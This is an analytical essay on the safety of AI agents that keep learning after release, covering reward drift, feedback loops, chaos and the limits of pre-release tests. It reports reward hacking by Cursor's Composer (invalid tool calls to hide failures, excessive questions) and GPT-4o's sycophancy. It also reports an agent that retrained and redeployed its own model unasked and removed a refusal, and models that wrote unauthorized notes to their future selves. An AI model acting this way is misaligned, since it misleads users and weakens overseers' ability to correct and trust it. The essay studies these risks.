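A checkable reward can favour unsafe behaviour. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes agents that could complete a task more profitably by exceeding their permissions. Before training, the agent completed the task within its permissions in 72.9% of attempts. After reinforcement learning on task success alone, that figure fell to 25.0%. When the reward also subtracted a penalty for each violation, it rose to 91.7%. More training can thus make an agent safer than it was at release, if the feedback includes the safety rule and a program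 can detect violations.

### From one round of training to thousands of live updates

Almost all of this evidence comes from training that people started, watched and stopped. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat one-off fine-tuning as an analogue of learning during use, and expect gradual, cumulative learning to offer more opportunities for the same failures. The basic mechanism is the same in both cases, because gradient descent computes updates the same way whether or not the training run has a planned end.

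The three tasks in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took 2,808 updates, a number that an agent learning from every request could reach in days. A model that changed once every five hours, Cursor's fastest pace, would need 19 months if each change were a single step of gradient descent. Smaller steps would delay the same damage but not prevent it, as long as the fast-slow approximation holds.

Live learning might weaken safety behaviour less than fine-tuning does in some respects. Most of the fine-tuning experiments used text written by other people or models and presented each subject in one block, whereas a deployed agent would learn largely from its own actions on a mixture of jobs. Gradual changes of task caused less loss of plasticity than abrupt ones. They may also weaken safety behaviour less, but none of these experiments tested that.

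Live learning is riskier in one respect, because developers no longer choose the data. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour, who may become less honest about how they spend their time. Someone could also feed a learning agent examples meant to weaken its safety.

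Experiments that update weights in response to individual requests are still rare. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), adapting several open models to the user's own prompt, with no harmful training data, raised average attack success over ten attempts from 4% to 17%. Most of the other models had 14 billion weights or fewer, and no experiment followed a model through months of the varied work a real assistant does. It is therefore unknown whether safety would level off, as Liu and colleagues found after a few hundred updates, or fall again when the work changed.

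## When the agent's actions shape what it learns

In most of these experiments, researchers fixed the training data before they began, but an agent that learns in use gets its data from people and programs that respond to what it does. Suppose a coding assistant starts to ask more questions before editing. Programmers start writing longer requests to avoid the questions. Those requests become training data, and the retrained assistant behaves differently again, which changes the next batch of requests.

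The joint state z left out the input x and the feedback r because they come from the agent's surroundings. If the surroundings respond to the agent, they need a rule of their own:

u(t+1) = U(u(t), a(t))

Here a is the agent's action, and u is everything around the agent that affects its next input and feedback, such as the project's files and the programmers' habits. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a passive form of this loop, in which users react to what the system did, from an active form, in which the system chooses its own next input, for example by deciding which tool to run.

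The loop also changes the earlier calculation of drift, in which an anchor of strength 0.01 held a constant push of 0.001 to an average displacement of 0.1. If users' responses add 0.005 to the push for each unit of displacement, they cancel half of the anchor's pull, and the average displacement doubles to 0.2. If they add 0.01 per unit, they cancel the pull completely, and the agent drifts as if it had no anchor.

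### Predictions that change what they predict

The most developed theory of such loops is about prediction. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes the applicant more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative. They study what happens when someone retrains a model again and again on the data that the previous model brought about:

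θ(t+1) = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears when a model with weights θ is in use. Its sensitivity s is a limit on how strongly the data respond to a change of model. For every pair of models,

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ s × distance between θ and θ′

The distance on the left is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

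For example, suppose an assistant estimates how many comments programmers want in each function. Left to themselves they want one, but they get used to what they see, and every comment the assistant writes makes them want s more. If each retraining sets the estimate to what programmers currently want, then

next estimate = 1 + s × current estimate

| Retrainings | Estimate if s = 0.5 | Estimate if s = 1.2 |
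|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 26 |
| 20 | 2.000 | 187 |

With s = 0.5, each retraining halves the estimate's distance from 2, so it settles there. With s = 1.2, the only resting point is −5, and each retraining multiplies the estimate's distance from it by 1.2, so the estimate grows without limit.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

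s < γ/β

γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If it is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best weights, so a change in the data moves those weights only a little. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change by one unit. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sβ/γ, which is below 1 under the condition. The comments example uses squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes s < 1.

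Learning more slowly does not help when s = 1.2. Even if each update moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to what programmers currently want, the estimate keeps growing, because what they want rises with it and stays above it. Smaller steps do help when people react against a prediction, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted little traffic there. When s = −1.2, full retraining overshoots by more each time, but with updates that go half the way, the estimate settles at about 0.45.

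A stable point isn't necessarily a good one, because stability means only that the model fits the data it brings about. At 2, the assistant's estimate is exactly right and retraining would change nothing, but programmers who had never used the assistant would want half as many comments.

Even by the model's own measure of error, a stable point may not be the best available. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads would be 70% without any influence, and that a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50% is added to it. Their formulas then give these results:

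| Forecast | Forecast chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

An exaggerated forecast has the lowest error because it pushes the coin further from 50%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A developer who searched directly for the lowest error would therefore get a model that exaggerates its forecasts and has more influence on the outcome. Checking that predictions match outcomes would expose the exaggeration but not the influence itself, since the stable forecast also influences the coin and passes the check. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the point more generally. It constructs predictors that actively shape the data yet make predictions computationally indistinguishable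 from the true outcomes, and it asks whether such predictors have any value.

The convergence theorem does not cover language models, because their loss lacks the curvature the theorem requires. Without curvature, even a very small sensitivity of the data to the model can keep retraining from converging. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, which uses a linear loss, the model's parameter alternates between 1 and −1 forever. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights.

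Another assumption, that D(θ) has no memory, matters more for a learning agent. It means that releasing the same model at two different times must produce the same data. But programmers who have worked with an assistant for six months don't respond as new users would. If a developer restores the released weights after those six months, the original agent will be working with users whose behavior has changed.

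### When changing the data improves the score

An agent can influence its data without being rewarded for doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the example of a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. The incentive to cause such a shift can be hidden, meaning that it exists but the learner does not act on it. This can happen when the learning rule scores each action only by its immediate result, so that later benefits have no effect on learning.

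To find out when such an incentive stops being hidden, they had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and adds one point in the next round, so always cooperating averages 0 per round and always defecting averages −½. The learning rule counted only the current round, and agents trained with its ordinary version learned to defect, as intended.

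Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The reward stayed the same, and each learner still learned only from the current round. But in large populations, the agents now often cooperated. The outer loop compared learners by score, and those that had happened to cooperate in the previous round scored higher.

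An agent can fail the same test without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, failed in three of five runs, with agents cooperating 80–90% of the time. These agents usually repeated their last move, so they often received the bonus for having cooperated before while cooperating again, and the estimates credited the bonus to the current move instead of the previous one.

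In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner and also changed the readership and the readers' interests faster. The faster change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that more capable learners are more likely to exploit the incentive. The researchers tried to remedy this by moving learners between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This brought the prisoner's dilemma agents close to their original behaviour in most settings, but it did not work well in the news service.

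The researchers programmed the simulated readers to change their interests, so the experiment can't measure how much influence a real recommender has. It does show that changing the learning rule can change how a system uses its influence, even if the score stays the same. Companies often have an outer loop of their own. An engineer who tries several versions of an assistant on live users and keeps the one with the highest usage is selecting among learners. The engineer could end up with the version that makes users most dependent, even though no version was trained to do that.

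### Agents that learn from each other

An agent's surroundings can include other agents that are learning too. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors. Each uses reinforcement learning to adjust how often to choose each option. If the players forget nothing, according to *Coupled Replicator Equations*, a later extension of this work, the learning follows a rule from evolutionary biology:

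rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (average score of option i − the player's overall average score)

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing option i. If one player chooses rock too often, the other moves towards paper, the first then moves towards scissors, and so on. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, Sato and colleagues found that the trajectory could be simple or chaotic, depending on where the players started. The game never changes and the equations contain no noise. The chaos arises because each player keeps adapting to a moving opponent.

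Chaos of this kind does not have to hurt performance. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that the players in Sato and colleagues' game still achieve their optimal scores on average over time. A tester who recorded only average scores would therefore miss that the two agents' choices were impossible to predict far ahead. In the paper's own model, however, chaotic learning persistently prevents agents with closely aligned interests from coordinating and leads them to use shared resources inefficiently.

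Adding players makes it harder for learning to settle. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) generated games with random payoffs and found that learning could reach a fixed point, cycle or become chaotic. For games with many possible actions, the range of settings in which learning reliably settles shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity.

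These are models of games, which differ from office work in important ways. Rock-paper-scissors rewards players for being unpredictable, while a team normally benefits when its members can anticipate one another, and few jobs have random payoffs. The miscoordination result is the most relevant to several learning assistants sharing one codebase, because it shows that common interests alone don't guarantee that learning will settle.

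### Live users as a source of reward

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is the best-documented product with a short loop. Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle that begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and ends with regression checks, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. Because the cycle is short, almost all the training data reflects the current model's own behaviour. The feedback is noisy, so training requires large batches. In comparisons on live users, edits by an improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

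The rewards twice favoured behaviour that nobody wanted, a problem known as reward hacking. The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor solved this by treating invalid calls as failures.

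In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. A risky edit could earn a penalty, but a question could not, so Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of editing. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

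In both cases Composer's own actions determined what it learned from, which is the active form of the loop. Making a broken call kept a failure out of the data, and asking a question avoided an edit that users might have rejected. The tests before each release don't appear to have caught the second problem, since Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching it. A benchmark of fixed tasks could easily miss it, because tasks that come with complete instructions leave little to ask about.

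Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users than in simulation, but is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users who need working code will complain, and each complaint helps the developers repair the reward. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which users dislike, but much weaker for behaviour that users enjoy, since they have less reason to complain about it.

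In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

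OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial could hardly have corrected the mistake, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. If a model has learned to please its raters, further ratings from similar people will make this look like an improvement. Cursor could detect the shift towards questions because it tracked the rate of editing separately from the reward.

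*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that quotes OpenAI's first statement, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer now, so it can't show what they would think of it after months of flattery, when their expectations may also have changed.

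OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, recognized the problem by Sunday, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. GPT-4o was not a learning agent, so its weights stayed the same until the reversal. An agent updated at Cursor's fastest pace would have gone through more than a dozen further updates between Thursday and Sunday night, each trained partly on conversations with an already sycophantic model.

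### An agent that retrained its own model

Cursor and OpenAI decided when to train and which data to use, but in an experiment by the AI security company Irregular, an agent made those decisions although nobody had asked it to train anything. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a system that used one open-weights model for two jobs. One instance worked as a coding agent, and another ran an application that translated plain-English requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. Since the model had never encountered kelp, the application at first got none of the test queries right.

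The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent could change the application's code, but it also had access to the model's weights and to tools for training and deploying a new version. It identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. Because the application and the agent used the same model, this also replaced the model that would run future instances of the agent.

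How often agents proposed fine-tuning depended on their abilities and surroundings. They were more likely to propose it if they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely if the problem had a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the project's files suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

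Irregular also showed that such an update can do more than repair an application. In one demonstration, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, an agent's update removed a refusal that the model had learned, and every service and coding agent that relied on the model inherited the change.

An agent can change its own weights without wanting to alter itself. Fine-tuning is an ordinary way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, the instruction specified only the result, and the researchers had left the necessary tools available. These facts are a fair objection to any suggestion that the agent wanted to alter itself, and Irregular presents the matter as a problem of authorization. But in the system's equations, the agent's action a now changes the weights w directly, without passing through a learning rule that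 the developers chose. An organization could therefore believe that it runs a frozen model while its agent is still learning.

### Three ways an agent's goals might change

So far the evidence concerns habits, such as asking too many questions. A goal is more general than a habit, because it is an outcome that an agent pursues in many different situations. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways learning after release could change an agent's goals: through the rewards of its work, reflection whose conclusions it keeps, and the spread of changes between copies of the agent. According to the post, all three are much more dangerous if nothing limits how far the agent can move from its released version and if people can't read what it has learned.

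The first is closest to what has been observed. An agent that negotiates all day may become better at manipulating people, and one rewarded for engagement may come to prefer what attracts attention over what is true. The post also suggests that jobs lasting several weeks could strengthen a tendency to plan for distant results. Rewards from live use have produced unwanted habits in Composer and GPT-4o, and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects. It is still a conjecture that such habits would turn into lasting goals.

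Most jobs, however, don't reward dishonesty, and both companies corrected the behaviour once they noticed it. Developers could also mix character training, which reinforces a model's intended personality and values, into every update. The post expresses cautious optimism about this, but the method relies on associations from the original training text, such as the one between describing oneself as honest and acting honestly. As learning moves the weights further from where the original training left them, there is less reason to expect character training to keep working.

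The route through reflection begins when an agent's values conflict. An agent that wants to be both helpful and harmless will meet requests where it can't be both, and it may decide that one matters more. A learning agent could keep this conclusion in its notes or its weights. The post focuses mainly on value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for reinterpreting one's values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism in this way. A change in an agent's picture of the world could have a similar effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for instance, first concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future but not about other people's.

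The case for this route rests on arguments and human analogies, and according to the post, several researchers disagree about what would trigger such a process. One objection is that an agent may think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. People also tend to interpret new experience in light of values they already hold, so reflection can strengthen those values as well as revise them. Some revisions would be welcome. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them as its own. But nobody, including the developer, knows in advance which revision an agent will arrive at.

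Goals could also spread between copies that share memories or weight updates, even if no agent plans it. Suppose 1% of the examples in a shared training pool contain some habit, these examples are 10% more likely than others to be selected for training, and each new model reproduces the mixture it learned from. The odds of the habit then grow by 10% per round, and after 49 rounds it appears in more than half of the output. At one update every five hours, this takes about ten days. The post cites an argument by Alex Mallen that goals involving long-term influence have a further advantage, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on.

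The existing evidence is for spread through text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that drew one another into misconduct through a shared message board. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports separate incidents during training in which OpenAI's models wrote unauthorized instructions into summaries for their own later use. Neither case involved copies that learned from one another through shared weights.

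Pooling updates across copies may make it harder for one copy's quirk to spread through the weights. If a thousand copies contribute equally to an update, each copy's quirk has a thousandth of the influence, and it remains rare unless selection favours it. The developer also has one model to examine and roll back instead of a thousand. People can read stored text, but an agent that keeps everything it has learned in files could reproduce its personality elsewhere by copying them, without stealing any weights.

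## How far ahead a learning agent can be predicted

Developers could manage changes in an agent's habits or goals more easily if they could predict them. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two possible obstacles to prediction, both known from dynamical systems theory. Small differences between agents may grow exponentially, which would make long-range forecasts worthless. An agent may also have several attractors, in which case every trial could end at one of them while some released agents end at another.

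A system can have either problem without the other, and a single weight is enough to show both. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use a loss with two lowest points, at w = −1 and w = 1:

V(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2

Gradient descent with step size η then gives the rule

w ← w + η w (1 − w²)

With η = 0.1, a weight that starts slightly above 0 ends at 1 and one that starts slightly below 0 ends at −1, so there are two attractors and no chaos. With η = 2, the weight jumps chaotically between about −1.41 and 1.41 and never settles.

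### Sensitivity to small differences

If nearly identical states separate with a Lyapunov exponent of L per update, an initial difference d has become roughly d × e^(LT) after T updates. A forecast is useful until this reaches D, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d × e^(LT) equal to D and solving for T gives the horizon:

T = (1/L) ln(D/d)

Suppose L is 0.01 per update, d is 0.000001 and D is 1. The natural logarithm of D/d is 13.8, so the forecast lasts about 1,380 updates. At one update every five hours, Cursor's fastest pace, that is a little over nine months. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast only to about 2,070 updates, or 14 months. Halving L instead would extend it to about 2,760 updates, so a learning rule with a lower L can lengthen the forecast more than a much better measurement can.

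In the one-weight example with η = 2, L is ln 3, or about 1.1, so a difference triples with each update on average. Two copies that start at 0.5 and 0.500001 have unrelated weights after about 13 updates.

Weather forecasters face this problem because they can't measure every gust of wind. Even a developer who copies every weight exactly can't treat d as zero, because nobody knows what the agent will encounter next week, and each unforeseen input adds an error. If every update added a new error of 0.000001 and all the errors pushed in the same direction, the horizon in the example would fall from 1,380 updates to about 920.

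Even knowing an agent's starting weights and the order of its training data may not be enough to predict its behavior. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a training run with both unchanged. The new models' failures to refuse harmful requests resembled the original's barely more than did those of models trained from a different random start.

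An outside tester without access to the weights has a harder task, because different states can produce the same test scores. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave copies of one partly trained language model different text for the last stretch of pretraining, then trained them all identically to follow instructions. A copy that had read ordinary web text and one that had read text about safety then scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. But after the same further training, the first copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the second's by 24.0, a difference that a forecast based only on their earlier scores would have missed.

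Randomness in an agent's inputs or choices doesn't remove the problem either. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that random systems also have Lyapunov exponents. The people and programs around an agent could make its path more or less steady, depending on how they respond.

### Attractors and their basins

A Hopfield network, which stores patterns in its weights, shows how a system can have several attractors. Suppose it has eight units, each of which is either +1 or −1, and stores two patterns:

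A = (+ + + + − − − −)

B = (+ − + − + − + −)

The weight from any unit i to any unit j is AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ. At each step, every unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total, which works out as

input to unit i = a Aᵢ + b Bᵢ

Here a is the number of units that currently match A minus the number that don't, and b is the same for B. If the network starts at A with one unit reversed, a is 6 and b is either 2 or −2. The A term is larger at every unit, so the network restores A in one step. A's basin is the set of starting states from which the network reaches A.

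A tester who always started near A would see the network reach A every time and would learn nothing about B. The network also settles at A and B with every sign reversed, although nobody stored those patterns. An unstable equilibrium can mark the edge of a basin, as it did at a weight of about 0.744 in the earlier two-variable example.

In a learning agent, the attractors might be low points of the loss, or notes that reinforce themselves by influencing what the agent retrieves. Random events can knock an agent out of a weak attractor, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that users can make an attractor harder to leave by rewarding its typical behaviour. An attacker could look for inputs that push an agent into a harmful basin, where it might stay long after the attack ended.

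### What trial runs can rule out

Suppose a developer lets 300 copies of an agent learn in separate trials and all of them end well. If a share p of such trials ended badly in general, the chance of seeing no bad ending would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of agents ended badly, 300 trials would all end well only about 5% of the time. A developer who sees no bad endings in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of agents end badly. With 100,000 deployed agents, that still allows up to about 1,000 bad ones. Lowering the limit to one agent in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials with no bad endings.

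The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If all 300 copies work with the same simulated programmers, one unrealistic feature of the simulation could keep every copy away from the same harmful attractor. The limit also does not apply when an attacker chooses the inputs, because those inputs are not random.

Trials also have to last long enough for the network to settle. In networks with strong Hebbian learning, Clark and Abbott found stable resting points whose number grows exponentially with the number of units. A finite network can be chaotic for a time before it settles at one of them, so a trial that stopped during the chaotic period would not show where the network would settle. Even a few hundred complete trials could reach only a tiny fraction of the resting points in a large network.

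One pair of nearly identical agents that separate exponentially demonstrates sensitivity, and one run that settles somewhere new demonstrates another attractor. But no finite number of uneventful runs can rule out either, because the next run might start in a region nobody has tried. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the boundaries between basins can be fractal, so even a dense sample of starting states may miss part of a basin.

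Finite testing can't rule out chaos or a second attractor in a learning agent, just as no finite list of questions can prove that a frozen model will never give a harmful answer. Ruling them out requires a mathematical argument about the learning rule. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem is such an argument, but it doesn't cover language models.

### How far real training runs diverge

Neural network training can be hard to predict. Jiménez-González and colleagues measured Lyapunov exponents directly in a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. They changed every starting weight by at most 0.00000001, then trained the original and altered copies without any randomness. At a learning rate of 10, which is far above normal, the exponent averaged about 0.68 per update, meaning that the difference between the copies nearly doubled with each update. It stopped growing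 after about 30 updates, when the copies were as far apart as the system allowed.

At the small learning rates that engineers normally use, none of the starting points showed exponential growth. *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, a 2024 study of 8,000 small training runs, found strongly negative exponents when the starting weights came from a wide range, meaning that nearby runs came together. So gradient descent does not always lead to chaos. But Jiménez-González and colleagues' network learned fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point was sensitive. A developer who wanted an agent to adapt as quickly as possible might unintentionally move it towards chaos.

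Larger networks need a different measure, because two sets of weights can be far apart and still work in much the same way. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) trains two copies of a network with different random choices, such as the order of the data, and then moves in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₁ + α θ₂

The researchers measure the error as α goes from 0 to 1. If the error doesn't rise, the two copies of the network are linearly mode connected. A rise is called a barrier and indicates that the copies have ended up in separate low regions of the loss.

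Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used this measure to find out when small changes matter. They copied an image-recognition network during training, altered one copy and trained both on exactly the same data. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. After 0.5% of training, the same small changes had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large changes had any effect.

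A learning agent starts from a trained model, and Kwok and colleagues found that trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than random ones, though with exceptions. On two language tasks, the version of BERT with the most pretraining was the least stable during fine-tuning, and longer pretraining also made a larger language model less stable as it learned mathematics. In their image networks, weight decay, which helps a model keep its ability to learn, made training less stable.

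These results also limit the use of the horizon formula. The formula assumes that the distance between the copies grows exponentially, but it did not, and the curves for small and large initial changes were almost indistinguishable. Where that happens, knowing the starting weights more precisely would hardly extend a forecast. The formula explains why prediction can fail, but no one yet has a trustworthy value of L for a language model.

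*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence of several attractors. It compares copies of BERT that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer. They did similarly well on ordinary test questions but fell into two groups with a barrier between them. Given "The dog scared the cat", models in one group tended to accept "The dog was scared by the cat" because it contains the same words. Models in the other group relied more on grammar.

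In a related task, recognizing questions with the same meaning, models near the boundary between two groups sometimes crossed it as training continued, while those well inside a group became more firmly part of it. The groups thus behave like basins of attraction, at least while the training data stay the same. This offers some hope for forecasting, since a model's position early in training gave some indication of where it would end up. But when an agent's work keeps changing, the loss changes too, and a basin that traps the agent at one point might later disappear.

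Evidence about safety behaviour is thinner and mixed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether narrow training could lead to a different outcome, and found no good run that was clearly better aligned at a similar training loss. A model's activations before the training also predicted some of the differences between its alignment scores afterwards. These results suggest that emergent misalignment is partly predictable. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trains each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset only once, so it can't show how much results would vary between repeated runs.

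### Weather and climate

The main reply to both obstacles is that developers rarely need to know an agent's exact weights. An agent's average behaviour might be predictable even if its individual answers are not. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather in London for a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

The one-weight example supports this reply when η = 2. Knowing the starting weight to six decimal places is not enough to predict its sign 20 updates later. But for almost any starting weight, the long-run average of w² is 1 and the long-run average loss is −0.125. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) describes a forecasting method that similarly reproduces the long-run pattern of chaotic systems after exact forecasts fail.

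Real training has a similar regime, called the edge of stability. Near a low point where the loss has curvature S, each gradient descent update multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time. In the one-weight example, S is 2 at both low points, so they stop being attractors once η exceeds 1.

In large networks, the highest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. The weights then oscillate, which pushes them towards flatter regions, so the curvature hovers around that value. The exact path is hard to analyse here, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derived an equation for the path averaged over the oscillations. It accurately predicted the long-term course of training in several kinds of network.

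This result applies only when every update uses all the training data, which is impossible for an agent learning from a stream of work. The theory is also unfinished. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) derives the averaged equation more systematically, but without a rigorous proof, and notes that it fails in some artificially constructed cases.

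Repeated training runs test the climate reply more broadly. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs of language models with up to 410 million weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, using three random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for a model trained to refuse certain requests.

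| Study | What stayed much the same between runs | What differed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Accuracy on new images (standard deviation about 0.03 percentage points) | Which images the network got wrong |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Average accuracy, except in two runs | Individual answers, with only moderate agreement |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Length of the reasoning (132 to 152 words) | Accuracy, by 7.7 percentage points |
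| *Safety for Whom?* | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (within 2.3 percentage points) | Refusals of harmless requests, by up to 8 percentage points |

Jordan's result is the clearest case where overall performance is predictable even though individual outputs are not. All 60,000 networks performed almost equally well overall, but 36% of them classified one test image correctly, and which ones did so looked random. Larger models may also be more predictable. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the output probabilities of separately trained models first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. The last phase was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest.

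But some averages in the table are harder to predict than others, and a developer can't assume that the safety-relevant ones will be easy to predict. In the Greek experiment, the choice of seed changed accuracy more than any change of data or method the researchers tried. Jordan's runs also no longer performed equally well when the test images came from a different source than the training images. A learning agent often faces a similar shift, because its next project may differ from everything it has learned from.

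An average can also hide two very different outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the final layers of a 500-million-weight language model with random ones and retrained it 80 times on the same mixture of text and multiple-choice questions. Some models scored close to 0% because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing, so the average described neither group. A model three times as large learned the format every time from the same mixture. Similarly, in the one-weight example with η = 0.1, copies that start at random on both sides of 0 have an average weight near 0, although each ends at −1 or 1.

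The climate reply therefore answers the problem of chaos better than the problem of several attractors. A chaotic agent that visits its whole attractor eventually shows its average behaviour, but an agent in one basin may never show how it would behave in another. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that even when long-run statistics don't depend on the starting state, they don't describe behaviour over a limited period, and a customer may use an agent for only a few months.

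The usefulness of an average also depends on how the developer deploys the agent. If there are 100,000 personal copies and a reliable forecast that 0.1% will become deceptive, the developer can expect about 100 deceptive agents but can't tell from the forecast which customers will have them. A single shared model, like Composer, follows only one trajectory, which affects every user, so its developer needs to know how much the possible trajectories vary around the average.

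## Does a test before release cover an agent that keeps learning?

Because nobody can yet forecast in detail how a learning agent will change, developers and outside testers rely on what they can measure before release. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Several researchers have argued that test results like these no longer describe such an agent. Put together, their argument has five premises:

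1. A pre-release evaluation measures a snapshot.
2. After release, the agent's behaviour depends on its joint state at the time.
3. Updates can change behaviour that matters for safety.
4. The changes depend on experience that testers cannot reproduce in advance.
5. No known bound keeps the changes within the range that testers examined.

Therefore, the test result does not by itself describe the agent in use.

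CodeBot could be as safe after six months as it was at release, or safer, but anyone who says so needs evidence besides the original test.

### Five versions of the argument

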